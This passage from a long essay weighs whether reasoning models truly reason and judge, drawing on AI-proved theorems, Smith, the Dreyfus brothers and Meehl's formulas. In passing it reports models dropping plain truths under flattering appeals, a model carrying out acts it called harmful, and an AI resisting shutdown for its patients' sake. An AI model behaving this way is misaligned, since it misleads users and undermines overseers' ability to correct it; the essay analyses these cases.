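The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect both what a person would write next and what has led to correct answers. A successful attempt may use a method that appears nowhere in the original training text. Felin and Holweg's criticism that language models are backward-looking therefore fits the first stage much better than this one. Their manuscript dates from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, which Kempt and Lavie count as the first reasoning model.

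The network can do only a limited amount of computing for each token, so it works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate results, sometimes at great length, and using them as input for the next steps. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that this lets such a network solve a larger class of problems. If one approach leads to a contradiction, the model can go back and try another. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and keep those that pass a check, which turns problem-solving into a search.

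A model's written steps are an incomplete record of its computation. Kempt and Lavie mention experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked in place of the written steps, apparently because they let the network do more computation. So a reader cannot always tell from a model's stated reasons whether its conclusion depends on them.

### Is simulated reasoning real?

Kempt and Lavie take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that behaviour alone can be enough for a system to have this ability. A pupil who copies her teacher's steps in long division gets correct answers before she knows why the steps work. They argue that a machine likewise reasons if it imitates the steps of thinking something through and corrects itself as it goes, whether or not it understands anything.

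Simulated addition gives the actual sum, so it differs from a simulated storm, which, as critics of AI often point out, makes nobody wet. Reasoning resembles addition in at least one respect, because a valid proof is valid however its author arrived at it.

Kempt and Lavie concede that reasoning models lack common sense and grounding, a connection between words and experience of the world. They call the models' reasoning brittle, since a badly formed question can disrupt it and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They regard it as fundamentally different from human reasoning.

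Their reply to Felin and Holweg is that most people do not reason like Newton either, and get by on habit and experience. That is true, but it does not answer their argument, which is about something that some people can do and, in Felin and Holweg's view, no machine can. A better reply would be an example of a machine doing it.

### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture iconic in the study of how hard problems are to solve. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the constraints can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can. Roughly, this means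 that a fast method for telling them apart would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has certified this one.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of storing information with enough repetition that a few spot checks will reveal errors. The proof uses neither of the two codes well known to specialists, the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and claims that she could piece together only with the help of OpenAI's Astra model. When Aaronson wrote, no human appeared to have understood the proof yet.

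This is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model only rewords its sources, since the sources did not contain the code. Such systems also don't always agree with the experts. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power. The school method gives a power of 3, and many experts were sure that the best possible power was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this over the decades. A machine that followed the majority of experts would have answered 2. OpenAI's October release included a method with a power of 9/4, and in November the company released a proof that no method can do better.

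This shows that a machine can reach a correct result contrary to prevailing opinion without stubborn belief. It is not quite a data-belief asymmetry, because a system that searches for proofs can try to prove a statement and its opposite without believing either, whereas Wilbur Wright had to believe in flight to spend years on it.

People have found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture easier to follow. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials (formulas made of additions and multiplications) whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose output lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the output varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. "Substantial" means at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*, where *d*, the polynomial's degree, is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. Aaronson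 (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof gives an influence of about 1/*d*⁶.

The result implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. If a quantum algorithm reads its data *T* times, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that it outputs yes. An ordinary computer can find the bit that most influences this polynomial, read it, substitute its value and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. The polynomial's value is then roughly the probability that the quantum algorithm outputs yes. For most inputs, the number of reads this takes is only a fixed power of *T*.

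David Turturean found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system built at the start-up Physical Superintelligence and a non-public Anthropic model. Four computer scientists then worked to understand it, with some help from Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) arranges the proof in four main steps and connects each to earlier work. Machine proofs can therefore contain ideas that people can adopt, even if some of those ideas look alien at first.

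### What "only computing" can still mean

Felin and Holweg wrote that a language model cannot produce new knowledge or solve new problems, apart from random flukes. That claim about performance is now false, because language models have produced hundreds of new results, too many to be flukes. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) records in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Felin and Holweg allowed in a footnote that future AI might replicate the kind of reasoning they described. But they also called the limits "structural", and the models that exceeded those limits were developed from the ones they were describing.

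The ability to formulate problems, which some people considered a higher form of intelligence than solving them, no longer sharply separates people from machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human help. People did pose the famous conjectures, though, and it is harder to devise a conjecture that occupies others for decades than to devise any conjecture at all.

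The claim about causal theories needs a different test. Nobody can intervene in arithmetic, so proving even a deep theorem does not show an ability to work out what causes what. A fair test would resemble the Wrights' task. Researchers could give a system an unfamiliar mechanism, let it choose its own experiments and see whether it can predict the effect of changing a part. They could also train a large model only on texts that predate a discovery, give it the observations that led to that discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself.

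Understanding is harder to test because people disagree about what it is. In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with a formal proof of 17.4 million lines. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. Researchers could hold a machine to the same standard by asking it to explain the central idea simply, use it on another problem and say where it would fail.

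Some critics would say that a machine could pass all these tests and still understand nothing, because understanding requires conscious experience. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) attacks people who respond to each new achievement by insisting that nobody ever doubted it and naming a harder one. The complaint is fair against anyone who once said that machines would never prove great theorems, but it does not apply to critics who have always held that understanding requires consciousness, although no theorem a machine proves could change their minds.

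Reasoning also involves keeping a conclusion until there is a good reason to drop it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five plain truths, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. They got models to abandon these truths or suspend judgement without offering any specific evidence against them. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. The newer models sometimes held out longer. Wilbur Wright, by contrast, kept his belief even when the evidence seemed to contradict it. A system can evidently be good at finding arguments and still be persuaded by bad ones.

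Everything these machines do is computation. Saying that they only compute implies that computation cannot also be reasoning, a claim that is much harder to defend. A system that drops a failed approach and finds a valid proof is drawing conclusions and revising them, so it is reasoning, at least in mathematics.

In mathematics, everyone agrees on what counts as a valid proof, and a program can check one both during training and afterwards. The Wrights had a similarly clear test, since a wing either lifted the machine or did not, though each trial took longer. In public affairs, no program can certify that a prison sentence is just or that a war is worth fighting, so developers cannot train a model on such questions the way they train it on algebra. They can reward answers that people approve of, but people also approve of bad policies. Skill at checkable problems may carry over to these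 decisions, but proving a theorem is weak evidence that it does. Even afterwards, a minister who raises a tax sees only what happened, not what would have happened without it, and her opponents may not agree that the result was good.

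## Does judgement need something that reasoning machines lack?

A minister who raises a tax has to decide what matters and answer for the result, and skill at proofs does not guarantee either. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing who died in 2025, thought that machines lacked something more basic than skill, a stake in the world they calculate about. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called what computers do "reckoning" and expected it to transform human life, but he argued that without such a stake, more data and computing power would not turn reckoning into judgement.

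### From memory sticks to responsibility

Early AI programs used symbols for ready-made objects, but Brian Cantwell Smith thought the world does not come already divided into objects. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) explains his example of a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how much detail one includes, since no fact settles when a rock is big enough to count. A ship's captain will mark rocks that a tax collector ignores. Picking out objects therefore already takes intelligence, and people do it in ways that suit their projects. Smith thought neural networks succeeded where the early programs failed because the networks start from fine detail, such as the pixels of a photograph.

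A thinker must also distinguish an object from a description of it. Suppose someone tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick first. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith argued that it cannot even register this as a mistake, because it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick its user meant. A programmer could make the computer check a serial number, but then it would accept any stick with a copied number. A good copy can fool the stick's owner too, but when she finds out, she will say that she wanted her own stick, however well the other one fitted the description.

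Smith called this deferring to the world. When a description conflicts with the world, we must correct the description. A present-day language model can explain all this, but explaining it does not meet Smith's further condition that a system able to tell appearance from reality also "must care about the difference" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). Smith wrote of computers that "Nothing matters to them", although they represent the world in ways that matter to their users.

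Reckoning is what a system does when it handles representations without understanding what they are about or being committed to getting it right. Smith defined judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and compared it with *phronesis*, the Greek word for practical wisdom. By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, which he thought compatible with caring a great deal. He was terrified that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgement, and that they would be so impressed by machines that they came to expect only reckoning from one another.

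*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (Schrier, 2021) gives the clearest example of the link between judgement and responsibility. A program can label a photograph "cat". A dinner guest might refuse to apply the label because the animal would then go on the menu, knowing that his refusal could upset his host or leave her hungry. The guest has taken a position that has unwelcome consequences for him, and others can hold him to it. Living creatures can be harmed or even killed when they misread the world, but a program suffers no harm when it mislabels a cat. Schrier notes that Smith did not rule out a genuinely intelligent machine and objected only to the current ways of building one.

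Someone can meet all of Smith's conditions about objects and stakes and still lack judgement in his ethical sense. A jewel thief, for example, can tell a diamond from a description of one, cares intensely about the difference and risks losing his liberty. Ethical commitment is therefore a further requirement, and showing that machines lack a stake in the world does not show that people with a stake have that commitment. Keer, who found much of value in Smith's work, also found it hard to tell where Smith was describing a specific mechanism and where he was sketching a vision. Without a mechanism, an observer has little basis for deciding whether a system cares or only acts as if it does.

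### Rules that experts outgrow

In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Smith described reckoning as "the kind of calculative rationality that computers excel at". Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's late-1990s essay *From Socrates to Expert Systems* had earlier applied "calculative rationality" to the reasoning of people who are still learning a skill and work things out from rules. The Dreyfuses' usage is narrower than the idea that a decision is solved once someone has computed the best-scoring option, since a learner may know that the rules do not cover everything.

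The brothers describe five stages of learning. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sound no rule adequately describes. A competent driver notices so much that she has to choose a plan to know what to ignore, and because she chose it, she feels responsible when it goes wrong. A proficient driver feels at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to work out whether to brake. An expert moves her foot without having to work out what to do.

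Stuart Dreyfus tested the last stage on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own over a series of games. The test involved one player, and it shows only that he did not need to calculate consciously. His brain may still have been calculating unconsciously.

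The essay criticised expert systems, which were programs built from rules that engineers had obtained by interviewing experts. The brothers argued that experts no longer use rules, so when an interviewer presses them for some, they repeat the ones they learned as beginners. A program built from those rules, they said, would be "at best competent". They were largely right about those programs, but their account of expertise now reads like a description of a neural network. They say an expert distinguishes thousands of special cases, having stored the outcomes of earlier ones, and a network trained on millions of examples does much the same. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and beat the strongest chess program of the time.

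AlphaZero also casts doubt on the brothers' claim that learners get beyond competence only through emotional involvement. They thought elation strengthens the responses that worked and remorse weakens those that did not. In a machine, numerical rewards can do this without any feeling, at least in chess.

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) reply to critics who point out that experts do stop to think. They say the claim that experts act without deliberating was always about normal circumstances. When a situation is familiar but the stakes are high, experts may examine their first impression and look for another way of seeing the case. When a situation is so new that they have no first impression, they go back to calculating like beginners. An intensive-care nurse who sees a cardiac arrest coming before the monitors show it has watched a great many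 patients, but no minister has that kind of experience of starting wars. People have the least experience to train their intuition in the largest public decisions, so the Dreyfus brothers' account covers only part of what people mean by judgement there.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also feared that requiring experts to explain their judgements would drive real expertise out of public decisions. A ballistics expert may recognise at a glance which gun fired a bullet, but a court wants her to list the marks and the principles that connect them, which is not where her skill lies. But the court has a reason to ask, because a confident expert is as convincing when she is wrong as when she is right. A record of how often her past matches proved correct would help the jury more than either her certainty or her list.

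### Values and probabilities

The brothers' criticism of rule-following doesn't apply to neural networks, but Smith's complaint that nothing matters to the machine still does. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop a similar complaint in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which compares people and language models at seven stages of forming a judgement. In the first two stages, people perceive the world and take in a situation, while a model receives text and cuts it into tokens. The other differences concern lived experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty and, at the last stage, values.

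Human judgement at this last stage is value-sensitive. It reflects what people care about, and they live with the consequences of their mistakes. A model's judgement is probabilistic or, in the paper's words, "simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context". When asked whether a patient should be told that her cancer has returned, a doctor weighs honesty against the patient's fear, and will have to face her the next morning. On this account, a model only produces words that are likely to follow the question.

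In support, the paper cites an experiment in which models systematically answered that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but that torturing a woman for the same purpose was acceptable. No sensible weighing of harms gives that result. Training had apparently made the models react more strongly to talk of harassment than to talk of torture. People's moral answers also change with the wording of a question, though seldom as absurdly.

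Still, a judgement can be both probabilistic and sensitive to values. Suppose we add to the question about the cancer patient that she has asked not to know. If this and other relevant facts change the model's recommendation as they would change a good doctor's, its probabilities are sensitive to values. Describing the output as a distribution over tokens is no evidence against this, just as describing the doctor's decision as a pattern of nerve impulses does not show that the doctor has no values.

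Several of the paper's other claims are too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models reason, but the proofs of 2026 refute this. They also write that a model must always produce an answer, but "I don't know" is an answer, and developers can reward a model for saying so when it would otherwise be wrong. Their point about consequences is stronger, because a model that gives the cancer patient's doctor bad advice loses nothing by it.

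They also argue that users who accept a fluent answer feel they know something they haven't judged for themselves, and that this is harmful even when the answer is accurate. Patients have always accepted diagnoses they could not check, but a licensing board and a court can hold a doctor accountable for hers. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on who is accountable for the machine's diagnoses.

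### A grant application in four steps

Arguments about whether machines can judge often treat several activities as one. Hill (2026) wrote *Judgement in the Age of Jev* in response to Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed to make simple, structured decisions quickly and cheaply. The paper distinguishes four activities in organisations. Prediction estimates what is true or what will happen. Evaluation checks a case against a criterion. Organisational judgement determines which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation determines whether those grounds are good enough to commit the organisation.

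Suppose a health charity receives an application for £200,000 to train volunteers in outlying villages, who would reach patients before the ambulance does.

| Step | The charity's question | What a machine can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How many volunteers will still be answering calls in two years? | Does this well if it has records of many similar projects |
| Evaluation | Does the application meet the published criteria? | Does this well and cheaply when the criteria are clear |
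| Organisational judgement | Are these the right criteria, and what follows from the evidence? | Offers useful arguments, but nobody has an agreed test of its conclusions |
| Authorisation | Are the grounds good enough to spend the money? | Can release money under a policy that the trustees set, but cannot answer for the decision |

Even evaluation has limits. If a summary leaves out that the ambulance service has not yet agreed to send the volunteers to calls, a flawless check of the summary will not bring that fact back. Nor does it help much to ask many models. Hill cites a test in which nine leading models, acting as judges of whether one statement follows from another, supplied about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, then averaging the scores of *n* judges is worth

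*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With *r* at 0.44, nine judges are worth 2.0 and a thousand are worth only 2.3. So a trustee who sees nine models approve the application should not treat this as nine separate opinions.

The criteria themselves may be the problem. If they reward the number of people reached per pound, they will usually favour towns, as the average wait did when the planners placed the ambulance. A good model will point out this bias if the trustees ask, and may do so more clearly than a tired committee. Deciding whether remoteness should count for more is what Weizenbaum called choosing. The charity has no record of correct answers against which to test either a model's view on this or the trustees' own.

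It relies on the trustees partly because they have to defend the grant to donors and can lose their seats over it. Hill notes that human reviewers can be biased, overloaded or politically motivated, and he does not assume that they judge better. He also notes that a policy can authorise routine decisions in advance. But someone still has to adopt the policy, and a donor who objects to the results will want to speak to that person.

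### Feeling, a body and something to lose

Judgement can be sound without feeling, which is an obvious candidate for what machines might lack. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars may feel nothing as she sentences the next one, and the sentence can still be just. Smith's defenders can answer that caring is more than a feeling. According to slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025), care orients people in the world, so that some things call for their attention and action, and nobody can properly tend to what matters while trying to optimise and control it. The second claim goes too far, because a father who takes his feverish child's temperature and calculates the right dose of medicine is tending to her by controlling the fever.

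Schrier suggests that what machines really lack may be a body that suffers the consequences of a decision. But most public decisions affect people other than those who make them. Judges do not serve the sentences they impose, and ministers rarely fight in the wars they start. A personal stake can also make a judgement worse, so the rules often require officials who stand to gain or lose from a decision to step aside. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case.

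Smith could reply that he never meant self-interest, and that the judge who steps aside can grasp what prison will mean to the defendant because she knows what it is to lose something. This has some merit, but the knowledge need not come from her own life. An obstetrician who has never given birth can learn from his patients what they fear and what they can endure. A language model has read far more such accounts than any doctor, but it is disputed whether it understands them.

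On a rival view, judgement needs only a reliable sensitivity to reasons. A system has this if it notices the relevant facts, gives each an appropriate weight and changes its conclusion when they change, even in unfamiliar cases. Evolution and upbringing made people sensitive to reasons partly through feeling and fear of loss, on this view, but a machine might become sensitive to them in another way. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best total consequences, can readily accept this, since she thinks a system that found that act would need nothing more.

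The difficulty is whether a machine can respond to reasons reliably. Someone who cares about getting a case right keeps looking for what she has missed when nobody is checking, and resists a flattering argument for the wrong answer. Some language models have given up plain truths because a user appealed to friendship. Commitment may be what keeps a judge responsive to reasons under pressure. If so, a machine needs commitment or something with the same effect. Researchers can test whether it has such a substitute by putting it under that pressure.

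The remaining question is whether a machine can answer for a decision. It can explain its recommendation, and its developers can correct it. But dismissing or fining it makes sense only if it has something to lose, and its promise to do better is worth little unless the promise lasts beyond the conversation. So the rival view gives a convincing account of what makes a decision good, but a much less convincing one of what makes someone responsible for it.

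### Can training produce commitment?

Anthropic has tried to train something like judgement into its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, compares guiding a model by clear rules with relying on its judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Good judgement can adapt to those situations, though outsiders find it harder to predict and assess. The company generally prefers judgement but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles in new situations rather than "mechanically follow specific rules".

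The document's language is very close to Smith's. Askell and colleagues define good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom" to apply them. The Dreyfus brothers would have recognised the document's comparison with experienced professionals, whom employers trust to work without a checklist.

They also give a technical reason. Training a model on even a narrow behaviour often changes its behaviour much more widely. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation became emotional, even when this did not help the user, it might learn to be an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

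Whether training can give a model a real commitment depends on what a commitment is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that training with human feedback only teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences. But parents teach honesty partly through praise and blame, and we don't usually call the grown child's honesty fake for that reason. If a commitment is a settled disposition to act on a value, even when this requires sacrifice and nobody is watching, then training could in principle create one, because training changes dispositions. If a commitment also requires that something matters to the one who has it, good behaviour alone cannot show that a model has one.

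AI systems do not yet behave well reliably. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that an Anthropic model often carried out acts that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Smith's argument predicts this kind of failure, since a system that can tell right from wrong but does not care about the difference has no reason to act accordingly.

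People also fail to act on what they say. A doctor who warns her patients about smoking may light a cigarette on the way home. Aristotle called such weakness of will *akrasia*, and nobody concludes from it that doctors are incapable of judgement. So a gap between what a system says and what it does cannot prove that the system only reckons. But the doctor may be ashamed and try again to stop, whereas a model usually carries nothing over from its failure until its developers retrain it.

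A machine that cared would bring its own dangers. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026) asks whether it would be wise to build one, because a system able to care could also set and evaluate its own goals. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Mitchell quotes, found some comfort in indifference: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." An indifferent machine can still do harm if its objective is badly chosen, but a hospital system that cared about its patients might, for their sake, resist being switched off.

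Askell and colleagues address this risk by asking Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values for now. They write that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone noticing. They ask Claude not to undermine the people with legitimate authority to stop it, even when it is confident that it is right, but they do not ask for blind obedience. Similarly, a junior surgeon may put down the scalpel when her supervisor orders it and argue about the order afterwards.

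## Do calculating systems decide better than people?

For almost a century, researchers have found that simple formulas predict human behaviour as well as trained professionals do, and often better. These formulas could not reason and had no stake in the outcome. Asking a machine to defer to people makes most sense if people decide well. If calculation beats experienced judgement at these predictions, insisting on human judgement will leave more patients wrongly treated and more prisoners wrongly held.

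### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, according to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025). Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

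The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if someone combined the facts in their head, and statistical if a formula combined them. The facts could be of any kind, including a nurse's note that a patient seemed withdrawn. In every comparison the formula did at least as well as the people. In one, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after reading their files and interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude test and the student's high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

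*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) brought together 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons between formulas and clinicians. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Grove and Meehl count one method as better in a study only if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By this measure the formulas did better in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64.

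Clinicians did at least as well as the formula in about half the studies, but in most of the 136 they had all the formula's information and more, which should have helped them. Professional experience made little or no difference to the result, and the eight studies that the clinicians won had nothing obvious in common. When the two do equally well, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less. Meehl once estimated that a hospital's case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

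### Adding up a few numbers

The formulas did not need to be carefully made. The usual kind, a linear model, multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes tried giving every item the same weight. He reported his findings in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

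Dawes asks how to compare a graduate school applicant who has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants differ, puts exam scores and grades on a common scale. Suppose the average is 650 for the exam and 3.5 for grades, with standard deviations of 50 and 0.2. If exam scores and grades have equal weight, the first applicant scores 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and the second scores 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the second ranks higher.

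The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes discusses. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

| What people predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
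| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones when the sample is small, because fitting builds the sample's chance variations into the weights. Dawes thought fitted weights were the better choice only with at least 15 or 20 cases per item.

All these correlations are modest. One dean, told that the formula's correlation was 0.4 and the admissions committee's was 0.2, answered, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that nobody had shown the remaining variation to be predictable. A young person's career depends partly on luck, which the committee could not predict, however confident it was.

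Dawes also gave human experts an essential role. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. The doctors knew which features to look for but were poor at combining them into an overall judgement. The experts' role is less secure now, because a neural network can learn from the images themselves which features matter.

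### Noise

In several studies that Dawes reviewed, researchers fitted a formula to an expert's past judgements, and the formula usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did. One explanation is that the formula applied the expert's policy more consistently. This consistency seems to have mattered more than the particular policy, because Dawes found that formulas with random weights did about as well, provided each factor counted in the right direction.

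Psychologists use the term "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan says that in American criminal courts, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats cases differently from one day to the next. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report a test in which several underwriters at an insurance company each priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

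It is tempting to think that such errors cancel out, but each customer gets only one price. If an insurance claim is worth £10,000 and two adjusters would offer £8,000 and £12,000, their average is exactly right, yet whichever of them handles the claim will be £2,000 out. Statisticians split the error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements around their own average. The adjusters have no bias and a noise of £2,000, which gives a mean squared error of 4 million. A formula that always offered £9,000 would have a bias of £1,000 and no noise, so its mean squared error would be 1 million.

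The formula is more accurate, but it underpays everybody. A claimant who gets a low offer from one adjuster can ask for another, whereas running the formula again will produce the same £9,000. But a constant error is easier to find and correct. Once the insurer notices the shortfall, it can add £1,000 to every offer.

### The broken leg

Clinicians often object that their patients are individuals and not statistics. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a physician who recommends a risky operation. A patient who asked how many people die from it would not accept being told that she was unique and that percentages did not apply to her.

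Recht gives a mathematical reason why formulas win. Suppose that 30 of every 100 parolees with the same record reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* of reoffending, and the penalty is the square of the difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for those who reoffend and 0 for the others. The average penalty is then

0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the rate for the whole group. A parole officer who switches at random between 0.1 and 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25. Recht concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average penalty. This is a little too strong, because the proof assumes that both sides have the same information and that past rates still hold. An officer may know something that is not in the record, and a formula can go out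 of date as the population changes.

Meehl's own example of such knowledge was a broken leg. If a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the 90 per cent. Meehl accepted this but wanted to know how often people are right when they claim to have found such an exception.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right, and an official then reverses 100 of the 1,000. Since there are only two answers, each reversal makes a right decision wrong or a wrong one right. The reversals therefore raise the number of right decisions only if the model was wrong in more than half of those 100. If the model was right in 70 of them, the official spoils 70 decisions and corrects 30, and the total falls to 760. If it was right in only 20, the total rises to 860.

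The official whose total fell to 760 had some skill at spotting the model's errors, but not enough to improve on its decisions. The model was wrong in 20 per cent of all its decisions but in 30 per cent of those she reversed. Reversing 100 cases chosen at random would have brought the total down to about 740.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for an official to improve on it by overruling it. If a model gets 950 decisions out of 1,000 right, an official who reverses 100 can at best correct all 50 mistakes and reverse 50 correct decisions, which leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged. To help, she would have to reverse fewer decisions and choose them better. Meehl proposed recording the reversals and checking whether the official or the model was right. An office that does this can let some officials overrule the model, or let all of them do so for certain reasons,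 such as a fact missing from the file.

### Jail or release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied 758,027 such cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The model combined many small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions.

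The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the model had chosen whom to jail, up to 24.7 per cent fewer defendants would have missed court with the same number in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed appearances. These would be very large gains, since defendants who have not been convicted can lose their jobs or homes because they are in jail.

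Nobody knows whether the people in jail would have returned to court if released. A judge may have jailed a man for vowing in court to flee. The file doesn't mention this, so the model treats him like men with the same record who returned after judges released them. If judges often notice such signs, the model underestimates the risk of releasing the people they jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using differences in leniency between judges, who received their cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 whom the lenient judge released, so they can use the model to pick the 10 riskiest for jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The model did better in this kind of test, which requires no guesses about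 how jailed defendants would have behaved.

But the test shows only that the model is better at choosing additional people to jail. It cannot show what would happen if the model released someone whom even lenient judges had jailed. The estimates of 24.7 and 41.9 per cent involve such releases, so they depend on outcomes inferred from similar defendants. They also come from a simulation in which the model's choices took effect, whereas a real court might let judges overrule it.

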